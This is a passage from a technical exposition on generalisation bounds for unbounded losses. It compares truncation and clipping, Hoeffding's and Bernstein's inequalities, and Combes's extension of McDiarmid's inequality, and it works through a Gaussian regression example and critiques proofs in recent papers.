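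3. For each allowed hypothesis, find an interval [a, b] that contains its loss at every point within the limits.
4. Clip the loss at b and apply Hoeffding's lemma. For a fixed w and with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, the mean of the clipped loss exceeds R̂(w) by at most (b − a)√(ln(1/δ₂)/(2n)).

A complete proof must also add the difference between R(w) and the mean of the clipped loss.

In step 3, different hypotheses can have different intervals, because Hoeffding's lemma uses only the width. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* therefore applies the lemma to each hypothesis separately. A theorem that needs a single factor for all hypotheses then uses the largest width. For the Gaussian NLL with s fixed for each hypothesis, the term ½ log(2πs²) shifts the interval without widening it. If the residual is at most M in absolute value, the width is M²/(2s²). A positive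 lower bound on s and an upper bound on the absolute residual are therefore enough to bound every interval's width.

Step 4 requires care with the definition of C. Alquier sets C = (b − a)²/8, the whole coefficient of t², but the PAC-Bayes bound for sub-Gaussian losses that follows contains C². For a loss in [0, 1], substituting C = 1/8 gives C² = 1/64, which is eight times too small. The correct term in the bound is λ(b − a)²/(8n).

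### The radius for a single residual

Consider a fixed hypothesis whose residual r has mean 0 and is sub-Gaussian with variance factor v. The tail bound for both sides is P(|r| > M) ≤ 2 exp(−M²/(2v)). Setting the right side equal to δ₁/n and solving for M gives

M² = 2v ln(2n/δ₁).

For the numerical example, let w have length 1 and satisfy ‖w − w*‖² = 8/9. The noise variance is 1/9, so the residual is Gaussian with variance v = 1. Let the model state the correct standard deviation, s = 1. With n = 10,000 and δ₁ = 0.01,

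M² = 2 ln(2,000,000) = 29.0, so M = 5.39.

The loss range is M²/2 = 14.5. When v = s², as here, it is simply ln(2n/δ₁).

The radius grows slowly with the number of examples, from 4.45 for 100 to 6.18 for a million. The tail bound is somewhat loose for a Gaussian. The chance that any of the 10,000 residuals exceeds 5.39 is only about 0.0007, less than a tenth of the allowed failure probability. Using the exact Gaussian quantile instead would reduce M to 4.89 and the range to 12.0.

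### Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities on the same loss

Suppose the total failure probability is 0.05, which leaves δ₂ = 0.04. Hoeffding's inequality gives

14.5 × √(ln 25/20,000) = 0.184.

Calculating directly from the lower tail of the loss, without truncation, gave 0.0173 for the same n and δ. Truncating and then applying Hoeffding's inequality is therefore more than ten times worse.

Bernstein's inequality needs the variance of the clipped loss as well as its range. The variance of the original loss is κ²/2 = ½. Clipping cannot increase it, because clipping never moves two values further apart. The bound is therefore

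√(2 × ½ × ln 25/10,000) + 14.5 × ln 25/30,000 = 0.0179 + 0.0016 = 0.0195.

This is close to the direct bound, although it uses the same truncated loss as before. The direct bound at δ = 0.04 would be 0.0179, so reserving part of the failure probability for the tail adds 0.0006, and the finite range adds 0.0016. Switching from Bernstein's inequality to Hoeffding's then adds 0.165, so nearly all of the deterioration comes from Hoeffding's lemma.

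On an interval of width 14.5, the lemma allows for a variance of up to 52.6, about 105 times the actual variance. The two bounds therefore differ by a factor of about ten, the square root of 105. Even with a better radius, taken from the exact Gaussian quantile, Hoeffding's bound is still 0.152.

More data doesn't repair it either:

| n | Loss range | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
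| 100 | 9.9 | 1.26 | 0.286 | 0.173 |
| 10,000 | 14.5 | 0.184 | 0.0195 | 0.0173 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.1 | 0.0242 | 0.00181 | 0.00173 |

Hoeffding's bound gets worse relative to the direct bound because the range, which grows like ln n, multiplies the whole expression. In Bernstein's bound, the range appears only in the term divided by n, so the looseness added by truncation vanishes as n grows.

How δ is divided matters much less. Reducing the failure probability allotted to the tail from 0.01 to 0.001, and allotting the rest of δ to the concentration inequality, raises Hoeffding's bound to 0.206 and lowers Bernstein's to 0.0191.

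Bernstein's inequality needs a bound on the variance of the loss, and the known v already used to set the radius provides one. If the tail bound above is all that is known about the residual, integrating it gives E[r⁴] ≤ 16v². With v = s = 1, the variance of r²/2 is then at most 4. Bernstein's bound rises to 0.052, which is still less than a third of Hoeffding's.

Maurer and Pontil prove a Bernstein-type inequality that doesn't need truncation. It replaces the range with the sub-exponential norm and the variance with a slightly higher moment. With fourth moments, it gives 0.035 for the example, which is better than Hoeffding's bound on the truncated loss but worse than Bernstein's. Truncation can therefore be worthwhile even when there is an inequality for the unbounded loss.

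### Bounding the residual directly or through norms

Many proofs do not bound the residual itself. They bound inputs and labels separately and combine them with the triangle and Cauchy–Schwarz inequalities:

|r| = |y − w·x| ≤ |y| + ‖w‖ ‖x‖.

This requires a radius for the input vector. If x has d independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation σₓ, Hsu and colleagues show that for every t > 0

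P(‖x‖² > σₓ²(d + 2√(dt) + 2t)) ≤ exp(−t).

The expression in the inner brackets is at most (√d + √(2t))². With t = ln(n/δ₁) and a union bound, all n inputs therefore satisfy

‖x‖ ≤ σₓ(√d + √(2 ln(n/δ₁)))

with probability at least 1 − δ₁. The same radius holds for any sub-Gaussian vector with mean 0 and variance factor σₓ² in every direction, since Hsu and colleagues prove their inequality for such vectors with the same constants.

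In the running example, d = 20 and σₓ = 1. If we divide the tail budget of 0.01 equally between inputs and labels, the input norm is at most 4.47 + 5.39 = 9.86 (9.12 without the final simplification). The label has variance ¼ + 1/9 = 0.361, so its absolute value is at most 3.31. For the hypothesis with ‖w‖ = 1, the residual is at most 13.17.

| | Direct route | Norm route |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the residual | 5.39 | 13.17 |
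| Loss range | 14.5 | 86.8 |
| Hoeffding's bound | 0.184 | 1.10 |
| Bernstein's bound | 0.0195 | 0.0272 |

Bounding the loss using norms makes the range six times wider. Hoeffding's bound grows by the same factor and becomes useless, because the loss is on average only ½ above its lower limit. Bernstein's bound grows by less than 50%.

The norm route gives a loose bound for two reasons. First, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is attained only when x is parallel to w, but in 20 dimensions a random x is nearly perpendicular to w. As the dimension d increases, the limit on ‖x‖ grows like √d, while the distribution of the residual stays the same. Second, the triangle inequality adds the magnitudes of y and w·x, although the two largely cancel in the residual of a good model. For the true coefficients w = w*, the direct route limits the residual to 1.80 and the norm route to 8.24, so the ranges of the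 squared loss differ by a factor of 21.

The norm route has one advantage, which is that its range holds for every allowed w at once, because its good event involves only the data. The direct event |rᵢ| ≤ M refers to one particular w. If the algorithm chooses w after seeing the examples, the event for the chosen w may have a smaller probability than 1 − δ₁. For a list of N hypotheses, a union bound over the list fixes this by replacing ln(2n/δ₁) with ln(2nN/δ₁). With a million hypotheses, each with v = s² = 1, the range increases from 14.5 to 28.3, which is still a third of what the norm route gives.

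The norm bound cannot be improved if it must hold for all w with ‖w‖ ≤ B. The largest value of |y − w·x| over this ball is exactly |y| + B‖x‖, attained by a vector parallel to x. This vector differs from one example to the next, so no single hypothesis attains the bound on all of them.

The direct route can also work for a hypothesis that depends on data, if each new example is independent of it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical study of training strong models on labels from weaker ones, considers a learner that receives a fresh Gaussian input xₜ at each step. Given the past, the relevant direction uₜ is fixed, so uₜ·xₜ is a scalar Gaussian. It exceeds a multiple of log d with probability decaying like exp(−c log² d) for some constant c, and a union bound extends this to all T steps. A standard Gaussian input has norm about √d, much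 larger than log d in high dimensions.

### Radii in proofs from 2026

Flow matching trains a neural network to move samples of random noise until they follow the distribution of the data. The network outputs a velocity, and its loss is the squared distance from a target velocity. Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions*, assume that the noise vector X₀ and the data vector X₁ are sub-Gaussian in every direction u of length 1:

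P(|u·X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(cσ²)).

To pass from directions to norms, they choose at most 5^d directions such that every vector's norm is at most twice its largest component, in absolute value, along them. A union bound over these directions and both vectors shows that a single example violates the limit M with probability at most 4 · 5^d · exp(−M²/(4cσ²)). They then choose

M² = 4cσ²[d log 5 + log(8n²/δ)].

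The number of directions produces the term d log 5. A union bound over the examples requires only a factor of n, not n². The extra factor of n reduces the failure probability for the whole sample from δ/2 to δ/(2n) and keeps the contribution of data outside the region small. In the regression example, replacing n with n² in the radius would increase the loss range from 14.5 to 23.7. Hoeffding's bound would rise from 0.184 to 0.301, but Bernstein's only from 0.0195 to 0.0205.

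Using a finite set of directions makes the radius much larger. For standard Gaussian data, cσ² = 2. With d = 20, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives M = 21.1, whereas the radius of Hsu and colleagues with the same failure probability is 11.2. The square of the first radius is 3.5 times that of the second.

On the good event, the network's output has norm at most B_v because its hidden layers have bounded outputs. The target has norm at most c_Z(2M + 1), where c_Z is 1 for rectified flow, the simplest version, whose target is X₁ − X₀. The loss is therefore at most (B_v + c_Z(2M + 1))² for all parameter values. It is also Lipschitz in the prediction with constant L = 2(B_v + c_Z(2M + 1)), meaning that it changes by at most L times the change in the prediction. Sahoo and colleagues apply their theorem to the excess loss, which they set to zero outside the region, and they take every expectation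 under the original distribution. Their proof uses the second moment of the excess loss, as Bernstein's inequality does, rather than Hoeffding's inequality. The main term of their bound shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, but its constant contains L² and so still depends on the radius.

Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, study a method that combines many predictors, some of which use a language model's judgement of which features are relevant. Their main theorem requires bounded predictions and a Lipschitz loss, and the squared error is Lipschitz only over a bounded range. If predictions and labels all lie in [−M, M], the derivative of (u − y)² with respect to the prediction u is at most 4M in absolute value. For sub-Gaussian predictions and labels, a union bound over about nLK variables, with L predictors and K cross-validation folds, gives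 a radius of

M = Cσ√(log(nLK/δ)),

where C is a universal constant. On this event the squared loss has Lipschitz constant 4M. The theorem's bound multiplies this constant by the largest prediction, M, so the two together contribute 4M², which is also the range of the squared loss on [−M, M]. Bounding a Lipschitz constant instead of the range therefore gains nothing here, and the logarithm appears in full. The number of predictors has little effect, however. In the regression example, covering 1,000 combinations of predictor and fold instead of one would raise M only from 5.39 to 6.54.

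Zhang and colleagues also give a result for unbounded losses that assumes the losses themselves are sub-Gaussian. Squared-error regression with Gaussian noise does not satisfy that assumption, so it depends on the truncation argument, for which they refer to standard methods.

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth, 2026) uses a similar radius for time series, where the task is to predict the output of a linear system from a single series of N observations. The squared error is clipped at C², where C is a constant times √(ln(3N²/(2δ))). The constant includes the largest factor by which any allowed predictor can amplify the noise, so one radius covers all predictors. The probability that any prediction error exceeds C is at most 2δ/3. The generalisation gap shrinks like 1/√N when the noise is bounded,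 like ln N/√N for a Lipschitz loss with sub-Gaussian noise, and like (ln N)^(3/2)/√N for the squared error. One factor of ln N comes from truncating the noise at a level proportional to ln N. This level is generous, because the largest of N sub-Gaussian noise terms is typically of order √(ln N), which is the order *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) uses for its inputs.

A proof can also leave the radius unspecified until the end. *In-Context Operator Learning on the Space of Probability Measures* (2026) truncates its loss at a free parameter t and shows that the truncation error is exponentially small in t. The prefactor grows only polynomially in the other quantities, so a modest increase in t makes the error negligible.

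Sometimes only part of the data needs a bound. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) assumes bounded inputs but leaves the Gaussian noise untruncated. The bound on the inputs limits the variance of every predictive distribution, so differences between Gaussian log-likelihoods are all sub-exponential with the same parameters.

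## Accounting for data outside the region

After truncation, Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality bounds the mean of the truncated loss. But a generalisation theorem has to bound R(w), the mean of the original loss over all examples, including those outside the region. The probability that an example falls outside the region does not determine the difference between the two means, which can be anything from negligible to the whole risk.

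### Splitting the risk

Fix w, and subtract the lower limit from the loss so that ℓ ≥ 0. For the Gaussian NLL with s = 1 this leaves r²/2. Let G be the chosen region for a single example z, and let p be the probability that a fresh example falls outside it. Then

R(w) = E[ℓ; z in G] + E[ℓ; z not in G],

where E[ℓ; A] means the expectation of the loss multiplied by 1 if A occurs and by 0 otherwise. The first part is the mean of the hard-truncated loss. For the second part, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

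E[ℓ; z not in G] ≤ √(E[ℓ²] · p).

The probability p of an example falling outside the region does not by itself determine how much risk lies there. In the numerical example, r is standard Gaussian, n = 10,000 and M = 5.39. The second moment E[ℓ²] is ¾ and the tail bound gives p ≤ δ₁/n = 10⁻⁶, so the risk outside the region is at most 0.00087. Suppose instead that the loss is ten million on one example in a million and 0 otherwise, and that G contains the examples with loss 0. Then p is again 10⁻⁶, but E[ℓ²] is 10⁸ and the bound is √(10⁸ · 10⁻⁶) = 10, which is exactly the population risk.

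For light tails, Cauchy–Schwarz is very loose. Write φ for the standard Gaussian density and Q(M) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds M. Integration by parts gives

E[r²/2; |r| > M] = Mφ(M) + Q(M),

which is 1.1 · 10⁻⁶ at M = 5.39. This is the risk that hard truncation loses. Clipping keeps a loss of M²/2 for each example outside the region, so it loses M²Q(M) less, and only 7 · 10⁻⁸ remains.

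If all we know about the residual is its sub-Gaussian tail bound, we can integrate that bound. The risk lost by clipping at b is

E[max(ℓ − b, 0)] = ∫ P(ℓ > u) du, with u running from b to infinity.

For a residual with variance factor v, P(ℓ > u) is at most 2 exp(−us²/v). With the radius from the previous section, the integral is (v/s²) · δ₁/n, or 10⁻⁶ in the example. Hard truncation omits a further b · P(ℓ > b) from the expected loss.

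| Method | Hard truncation | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian calculation | 1.1 · 10⁻⁶ | 7.0 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Integrating the tail bound | 1.6 · 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 · 10⁻⁶ |
| Cauchy–Schwarz with p = 10⁻⁶ | 8.7 · 10⁻⁴ | 8.7 · 10⁻⁴ |

Even the largest of these is small compared with the Bernstein bound of 0.0195, but the Cauchy–Schwarz term can still worsen the convergence rate. With p = δ₁/n, it shrinks like 1/√n, which is fast enough if the main term is of the same order but too slow if the main term shrinks like 1/n. This is why the radius in Sahoo and colleagues includes n². It makes the probability that one example falls outside the region at most δ/(2n²), whose square root is of order 1/n, like their main term.

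In sequential problems, the mean lost to truncation can accumulate across steps. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* truncates the noise at each training step. The truncated noise no longer has mean zero given the past, so the proof subtracts its conditional mean and bounds that mean with Cauchy–Schwarz. The bound is of order exp(−c log² d) per step for some constant c, which is small enough that the sum over all T steps stays small.

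### A theorem with both failure probabilities

Suppose that ℓ(w, z) lies between 0 and b for every z in G, that E[ℓ²] is finite, and that p ≤ δ₁/n. Then for a w fixed before the data are drawn, with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂,

R(w) − R̂(w) ≤ b · √(ln(1/δ₂)/(2n)) + √(E[ℓ²] · p).

1. Let A be the event that all n training examples lie in G. By the union bound, A fails with probability at most np ≤ δ₁.
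2. Let ℓ′ equal ℓ inside G and 0 outside. Under the original distribution, the n values of ℓ′ are independent and lie in [0, b]. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean of ℓ′ minus its training average by the first term, except with probability δ₂.
3. If A occurs, the training average of ℓ′ is R̂(w).
4. The mean of ℓ′ falls short of R(w) by E[ℓ; z not in G], which is at most the second term.

The proof adds the probabilities of two failures, which is valid however the two depend on each other, and it never conditions on A. With δ₁ = 0.01 and δ₂ = 0.04, the bound for the example is 0.184 + 0.001 = 0.185. Using Bernstein's inequality in step 2 lowers the bound to 0.0204, and also replacing Cauchy–Schwarz with the exact Gaussian calculation lowers it to 0.0195.

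A proof with more failure events divides δ among them. With K samples and a total failure probability of ξ, *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) assigns ξ/4 to truncation, or ξ/(4K) per sample, and the rest to Bernstein's inequality. The exact shares have little effect on the bound when they enter it only through logarithms.

### The conditional mean and Combes's counterexample

Many proofs condition on the good event instead, and so bound the conditional mean E[ℓ | G]. The mean shift is

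R(w) − E[ℓ | G] = p · (E[ℓ | not G] − E[ℓ | G]).

In the Gaussian example the shift is 1.07 · 10⁻⁶, slightly less than with hard truncation, because conditioning divides by 1 − p. For the loss with rare values of ten million, the conditional mean is 0 and the shift is 10.

*An extension of McDiarmid's inequality* (Combes, 2015) gives an example in which the shift stays the same while the exceptional event becomes exponentially rare. It uses n fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and a function f that equals 2ⁿ if every toss is 0 and equals 0 otherwise. The exceptional outcome has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the mean of f is 2ⁿ · 2⁻ⁿ = 1 for every n. With 20 coins, f is 0 in all but about one in a million repetitions, and with 100 coins nobody would ever see a nonzero value.

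On the good set f is constant, so it is concentrated around its conditional mean of 0. A theorem whose assumptions concern only the good set and its probability therefore cannot give concentration around the ordinary mean. That also requires information about f off the set, such as a second moment. In this example E[f²] is 2ⁿ, and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the shift between the two means by √(2ⁿ · 2⁻ⁿ) = 1, which is again the exact shift.

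### When conditioning destroys independence

Conditioning on the good event can also invalidate the concentration inequality by making the examples dependent. The examples stay independent if the good event is a product event, which only requires each example to lie in its own region. *Distribution-dependent concentration inequalities for tighter generalization bounds* (2016) uses such product sets to extend Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities.

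Combes's good set is not a product. With two fair coins, it excludes only the outcome 00, leaving three equally likely outcomes. The coins are then dependent, because if the first shows 0, the second must show 1. Each coin shows 1 with probability 2/3, but both show 1 with probability 1/3, not the 4/9 that independence would give.

Joint events like this are common in learning theory. Examples are the event that the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' empirical covariance matrix stays within a limit and the event that training converges.

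Whether an event is a product also depends on what counts as one example. *In-Context Operator Learning on the Space of Probability Measures* trains a model on N prompts, each consisting of many Gaussian vectors. Its good event limits the empirical covariance of half the vectors in each prompt. Conditioning on this event would make vectors within a prompt dependent, but the N prompts would remain independent because the limit applies to each prompt separately. This distinction doesn't affect the proof because it truncates the loss instead of conditioning, which any proof can do.

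### McDiarmid's inequality

Truncating each loss works when the quantity of interest is an average. For more complicated functions of the training set, such as the largest gap over a class of hypotheses, the standard tool is McDiarmid's inequality. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent, and suppose that changing the i-th input alone, whatever the others are, changes f(X₁, …, Xₙ) by at most cᵢ. Then for every ε ≥ 0

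P(f − Ef ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

For the average of n losses in [a, b], each cᵢ is (b − a)/n, and the result is Hoeffding's inequality.

The proof in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) reveals the inputs one at a time and tracks the expected value of f given those seen so far. This expectation starts at Ef and ends at f. Its change at step i has conditional mean zero. Because the unseen inputs are independent of Xᵢ, their distribution is the same whatever value Xᵢ takes, so the new expectation can vary by at most cᵢ and the change lies in an interval of width cᵢ. Hoeffding's lemma then bounds the conditional log-MGF of the change by t²cᵢ²/8. Adding these bounds shows that f is sub-Gaussian with variance factor (c₁² + … + cₙ²)/4, and the Chernoff bound turns this into a tail bound.

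If we knew only that each step is at most cᵢ in absolute value, the interval would have width 2cᵢ and the exponent would be four times smaller. Without independence, the value of Xᵢ could change the distribution of all later inputs, and cᵢ would no longer bound the step.

The operator-learning proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to the largest gap over all allowed parameter values θ, with truncated losses between 0 and C. It uses 2C/N as the most this gap can change when one of the N prompts is replaced, and it bounds the probability of an excess of s by exp(−Ns²/C²). With cᵢ = 2C/N, the inequality gives only the weaker bound exp(−Ns²/(2C²)). However, two numbers in [0, C] differ by at most C, so cᵢ can be reduced to C/N, which gives exp(−2Ns²/C²), a tighter bound than the one in the proof.

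### Combes's extension

With an unbounded loss, changing one example can change the average by any amount, so McDiarmid's condition fails. Combes assumes it only on a good set Y of training sets. Write d(x, y) for the sum of the cᵢ over the positions where x and y differ. The assumption is that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y in Y.

The condition on f covers every pair of points in Y, including pairs that differ in several positions. On the full product space, checking pairs that differ in one position would be enough, because we can change the inputs one at a time. But Y may not contain the intermediate points. If Y contains only 00 and 11, for example, no two of its points differ in a single position, so the one-position condition doesn't constrain f.

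Let p_Y be the probability that the training set falls outside Y, let m be the conditional mean of f given Y, and let c̄ be the sum of the cᵢ. The theorem states that for every ε ≥ p_Y c̄

P(f − m ≥ ε) ≤ p_Y + exp(−2(ε − p_Y c̄)²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

The values of f outside Y do not appear anywhere, and f can even be unbounded there. The proof replaces f by a function that agrees with it on Y and satisfies McDiarmid's condition everywhere:

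g(x) = the infimum over y in Y of f(y) + d(x, y).

1. For x in Y, the choice y = x gives g(x) ≤ f(x). The assumption gives f(x) ≤ f(y) + d(x, y) for every y in Y, so g(x) ≥ f(x). Hence g = f on Y.
2. By the triangle inequality, d(x, y) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, y). Taking the infimum over y gives g(x) ≤ g(x′) + d(x, x′). Swapping x and x′ shows that g satisfies McDiarmid's condition on the whole space.
3. Since d is never more than c̄, g is at most the infimum of f on Y plus c̄, and hence at most m + c̄. Its mean is therefore at most (1 − p_Y)m + p_Y(m + c̄) = m + p_Y c̄.
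4. McDiarmid's inequality applies to g under the original distribution, with all inputs still independent. Outside an event of probability p_Y, f and g agree.

Step 3 introduces the correction p_Y c̄. Combes has in mind a p_Y that is exponentially small in n, so the correction hardly matters, but it matters a great deal if we set p_Y = δ₁. In the running example, let Y require all residuals to be at most 5.39, so that p_Y ≤ 0.01. For an average, c̄ is b = 14.5 whatever n is. The correction is then 0.145, which raises the bound from 0.184 to 0.329. More data would not remove the correction, but a wider region shrinks it. Reducing p_Y to 0.0001 raises b to 19.1 but cuts the correction to 0.002, giving a total of 0.236. The theorem is not needed here because Y is a product event. It is useful for joint events and for functions that are not averages.

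The result still concerns m. If |f| never exceeds F, Combes notes, the two means differ by at most 2p_Y F. For the average of independent losses with finite variance Var, Cauchy–Schwarz gives another bound that covers unbounded losses:

|R(w) − m| ≤ √(Var · p_Y/n)/(1 − p_Y).

This is 0.0007 in the example with p_Y = 0.01, and it holds for joint events too.

Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, use an earlier extension of McDiarmid's inequality, which gives concentration around the ordinary mean. It allows changes larger than c with small probability but requires a second constant that bounds every change. This constant is infinite for the Gaussian NLL. In Combes's coin example it is 2ⁿ, and the sample size from which the earlier theorem applies depends on it. The exponent in Kutin and Niyogi's simplified statement is also 80 times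 smaller than McDiarmid's. *Deviation bound for non-causal machine learning* (2020) uses Combes's version because the paper's weaker assumptions bound the differences only with high probability.

Other extensions don't require bounded differences, but instead place conditions on the differences' tails or moments. Kontorovich's inequality is one of these, and belongs with the stability theorems. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (Eshima, Esposito and Paudice, 2026) shows that no good set is needed if f is bounded above. For each input, consider how much f could rise if that input alone changed. Let V be a bound on the sum of the conditional second moments of these possible rises, valid for all values of the other inputs. Then f exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/(2V)).

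Applying the theorem to f = −R̂(w), with a nonnegative loss that can come arbitrarily close to 0, gives V = E[ℓ²]/n. This yields the same second-moment bound that followed earlier from two elementary inequalities, which is 0.021 in the example. For a plain average, this bound is tighter than the one from the Hoeffding-based truncation argument by a factor of nearly nine, and it requires no tail event. Unlike the elementary argument, the theorem also covers functions that are not averages.

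### An upper bound needs no good event

Most generalisation theorems bound R(w) from above, and for these the union bound over examples is unnecessary. Clip the loss at a fixed cap b. The clipped loss never exceeds the original, so the clipped empirical risk is at most R̂(w) for every possible training set. Hoeffding's inequality for the clipped loss then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(w) ≤ R̂(w) + b · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + E[max(ℓ − b, 0)].

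The last term is the clipping bias. The cap no longer has to exceed all n training losses, so it doesn't have to grow with n, and all of δ can be used for the concentration inequality.

With the cap at |r| = 4, b is 8. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding term falls from 0.184 to 0.098, and the bias is 6 · 10⁻⁵. About 47% of training sets of this size contain at least one residual beyond 4. The bound above still holds for 95% of training sets, whereas an argument that works only if all residuals are inside the region would have a failure probability of almost one half.

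We can lower the cap further. Lowering b by a small amount reduces the Hoeffding term at the rate √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) and increases the bias at the rate P(ℓ > b). The best cap makes these rates equal. Here it is at |r| = 2.5, which clips 1.2% of examples and gives a Hoeffding term of 0.038 and a bias of 0.011, for a total of 0.049. Bernstein's inequality still gives a smaller total, 0.0182 including the bias with the cap at 4, which is close to the 0.0173 from the direct calculation.

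The bias depends on the data distribution, so showing that it is small requires an assumption or a separate argument. For instance, if we know only that the residual is sub-Gaussian with variance factor 1, we can bound the bias by 2 exp(−8), or about 0.0007, at the cap of 4. We must fix the cap before seeing the data, unless the proof covers a list of caps with a union bound.

The shortcut works in one direction only. To bound R̂(w) from above by R(w), we have to control unusually large training losses, and clipping discards exactly those. Proofs about the hypothesis ŵ with the smallest empirical risk appear to need both directions, because they compare ŵ with the best hypothesis w°. But they need the second direction only for w°:

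R(ŵ) − R(w°) = [R(ŵ) − R̂(ŵ)] + [R̂(ŵ) − R̂(w°)] + [R̂(w°) − R(w°)].

The middle bracket is at most 0. The first bracket is an upper bound on a risk, so clipping handles it, although the proof has to cover every hypothesis that ŵ could be. The third bracket involves a single hypothesis that does not depend on the data, and for the Gaussian NLL the sub-gamma bound applies to it without truncation. The operator-learning proof is correct but uses a stronger condition than necessary. It requires the good event to hold for all N training prompts, so that the minimiser of the original empirical risk also minimises the truncated one.

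### Theorems about an expectation

Some theorems bound the expected gap E[R(W) − R̂(W)], where W is the learned hypothesis and the expectation is over all training sets. These theorems have no confidence level from which to subtract δ₁. Suppose an algorithm has a gap of at most 0.01 on 99% of training sets and a gap of a million on the rest. A theorem with δ = 0.01 can correctly bound the gap by 0.01, but the expected gap is about 10,000.

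To bound an expectation, the proof has to add what the bad event contributes:

E[gap] = E[gap; A] + E[gap; not A].

If the gap never exceeds K, the cases where A fails contribute at most K · P(not A) to the expected gap. Otherwise, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds their contribution by √(E[gap²] · P(not A)), which requires the learned hypothesis's gap to have a finite second moment.

The appendix of *In-Context Operator Learning on the Space of Probability Measures* accounts for data outside the region twice, a few pages apart, once correctly and once incorrectly. One part of the analysis drops the Gaussian assumption and assumes only that the data vectors have a third moment of at most M̃. It truncates them to a ball of radius M̃n^(1/3), where n is the number of samples per task. To bound an expectation over training sets, it assumes "without loss of generality" that all the training data lie in the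 ball, then sets the difference between the original and truncated empirical risks to 0.

Assuming that all the data lie in the ball loses generality, because the expectation includes training sets with data outside it. These sets need not be rare. By Markov's inequality, a given vector lies outside the ball with probability at most 1/(M̃²n). A union bound over N tasks with n samples each then bounds the probability that any vector lies outside by N/M̃², which grows with the number of tasks and exceeds 1 once N > M̃².

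The term set to 0 can be bounded without changing the stated rate. The loss compares two distributions through a kernel, a function of pairs of samples. If the kernel is bounded, samples outside the ball change the empirical risk by at most a constant times their share of the sample. The expected share is at most 1/(M̃²n), and the paper's bound already contains a term of order 1/n. For the quadratic kernel, the effect depends on the expected squared norm outside the ball, which is at most M̃ divided by the radius. This is of order n^(−1/3), and the bound already contains a term of that order too. The part of the proof that measures the size of the hypothesis class would also have to account for prompts outside the ball.

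Later in the same proof, a bound on that size holds only with probability 1 − η, so the proof multiplies this bound by 1 − η and adds η times the largest possible value. It takes η of order N^(1/(8D))/√s, where s is the number of samples in a prompt and D is the larger of two dimensions. A term of exactly this order appears in the final theorem, as it should when an expectation bound accounts for a failure probability.

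The paper proves its Gaussian theorem with high probability, then derives a version in expectation by "integrating the tail". This works if the bound is available at every failure probability δ, rather than only at a single value such as 0.05, and grows slowly as δ falls. The truncation level t is used only in the analysis, so it can be different for each δ. The error bound grows polynomially in t while the failure probability falls exponentially, so the integral is finite.

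Clipping the loss again avoids the bad event, because for every training set the gap is at most the gap of the clipped loss plus the clipping bias of W. An in-expectation theorem for bounded losses bounds the expected gap of the clipped loss, and adding the average bias gives a bound for the original loss. In the running example with s = 1 and ‖w‖ ≤ 1, a cap of b = 20 keeps the bias below 0.001 for every allowed w, so the average bias is also below 0.001 however the algorithm chooses w. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* likewise adds the truncation error to its in-expectation bound as an explicit tail expectation.

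### A checklist of errors

- **Comparing the empirical risk with the conditional mean.** A bound derived conditionally on the good event has E[ℓ | G] on its left side. Replacing this with R(w) requires a bound on the mean shift. A quick test is to apply the finished theorem to the loss that is ten million on one example in a million. If the theorem's assumptions allow this loss and the bound comes out far below 10 when all training losses are 0, a term is missing.
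- **Fixing the region with the learned hypothesis.** The condition |y − ŵ·x| ≤ M looks like a separate limit on each example, but ŵ depends on all of them. If the model fits every training label exactly, as it can with 20 coefficients and 10 examples, all training residuals lie within any M > 0, however small, while those on new data do not. The region has to come from limits on x and y, from a union bound over hypotheses, or from data that did not influence ŵ.
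- **Counting a per-example failure probability once.** Setting 2 exp(−M²/2) = 0.01 gives M = 3.26, which is a valid 99% limit for one residual. Among 10,000 residuals about 11 lie beyond it, and the probability that none does is roughly 1 in 84,000. A proof that needs all examples inside must use δ₁/n. If each example is itself a prompt with many vectors, the count has to include every vector in every prompt.
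- **Letting the range grow without recording its log n.** To bring the Hoeffding bound in the example down to 0.1, a calculation with the range fixed at 14.5 asks for about 33,900 examples. At that sample size the range has already grown to 15.7. The true requirement is about 40,800, which we find by repeating the calculation until the answer stops changing. *Stability of In-Context Learning* points out this circularity in its own sample-size condition, where K also appears inside log(8K/ξ), and suggests either one such iteration or substituting a known maximum for K.

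## Using the loss bound in a PAC-Bayes theorem

Most of the bounds so far hold for a hypothesis fixed before anyone sees the data. PAC-Bayes theorems also cover learned hypotheses, even when the algorithm chooses from infinitely many. They need an MGF bound averaged over the hypotheses, and for regression with a Gaussian prior that average can be infinite.

### Prior, posterior and change of measure

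In PAC-Bayes, the algorithm returns a probability distribution ρ over hypotheses, called the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. The prior π is a distribution over the same hypotheses, fixed before seeing the data. The theorem bounds E_ρ R(w), the average population risk of a hypothesis w drawn from ρ.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

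KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ ln(ρ(w)/π(w)),

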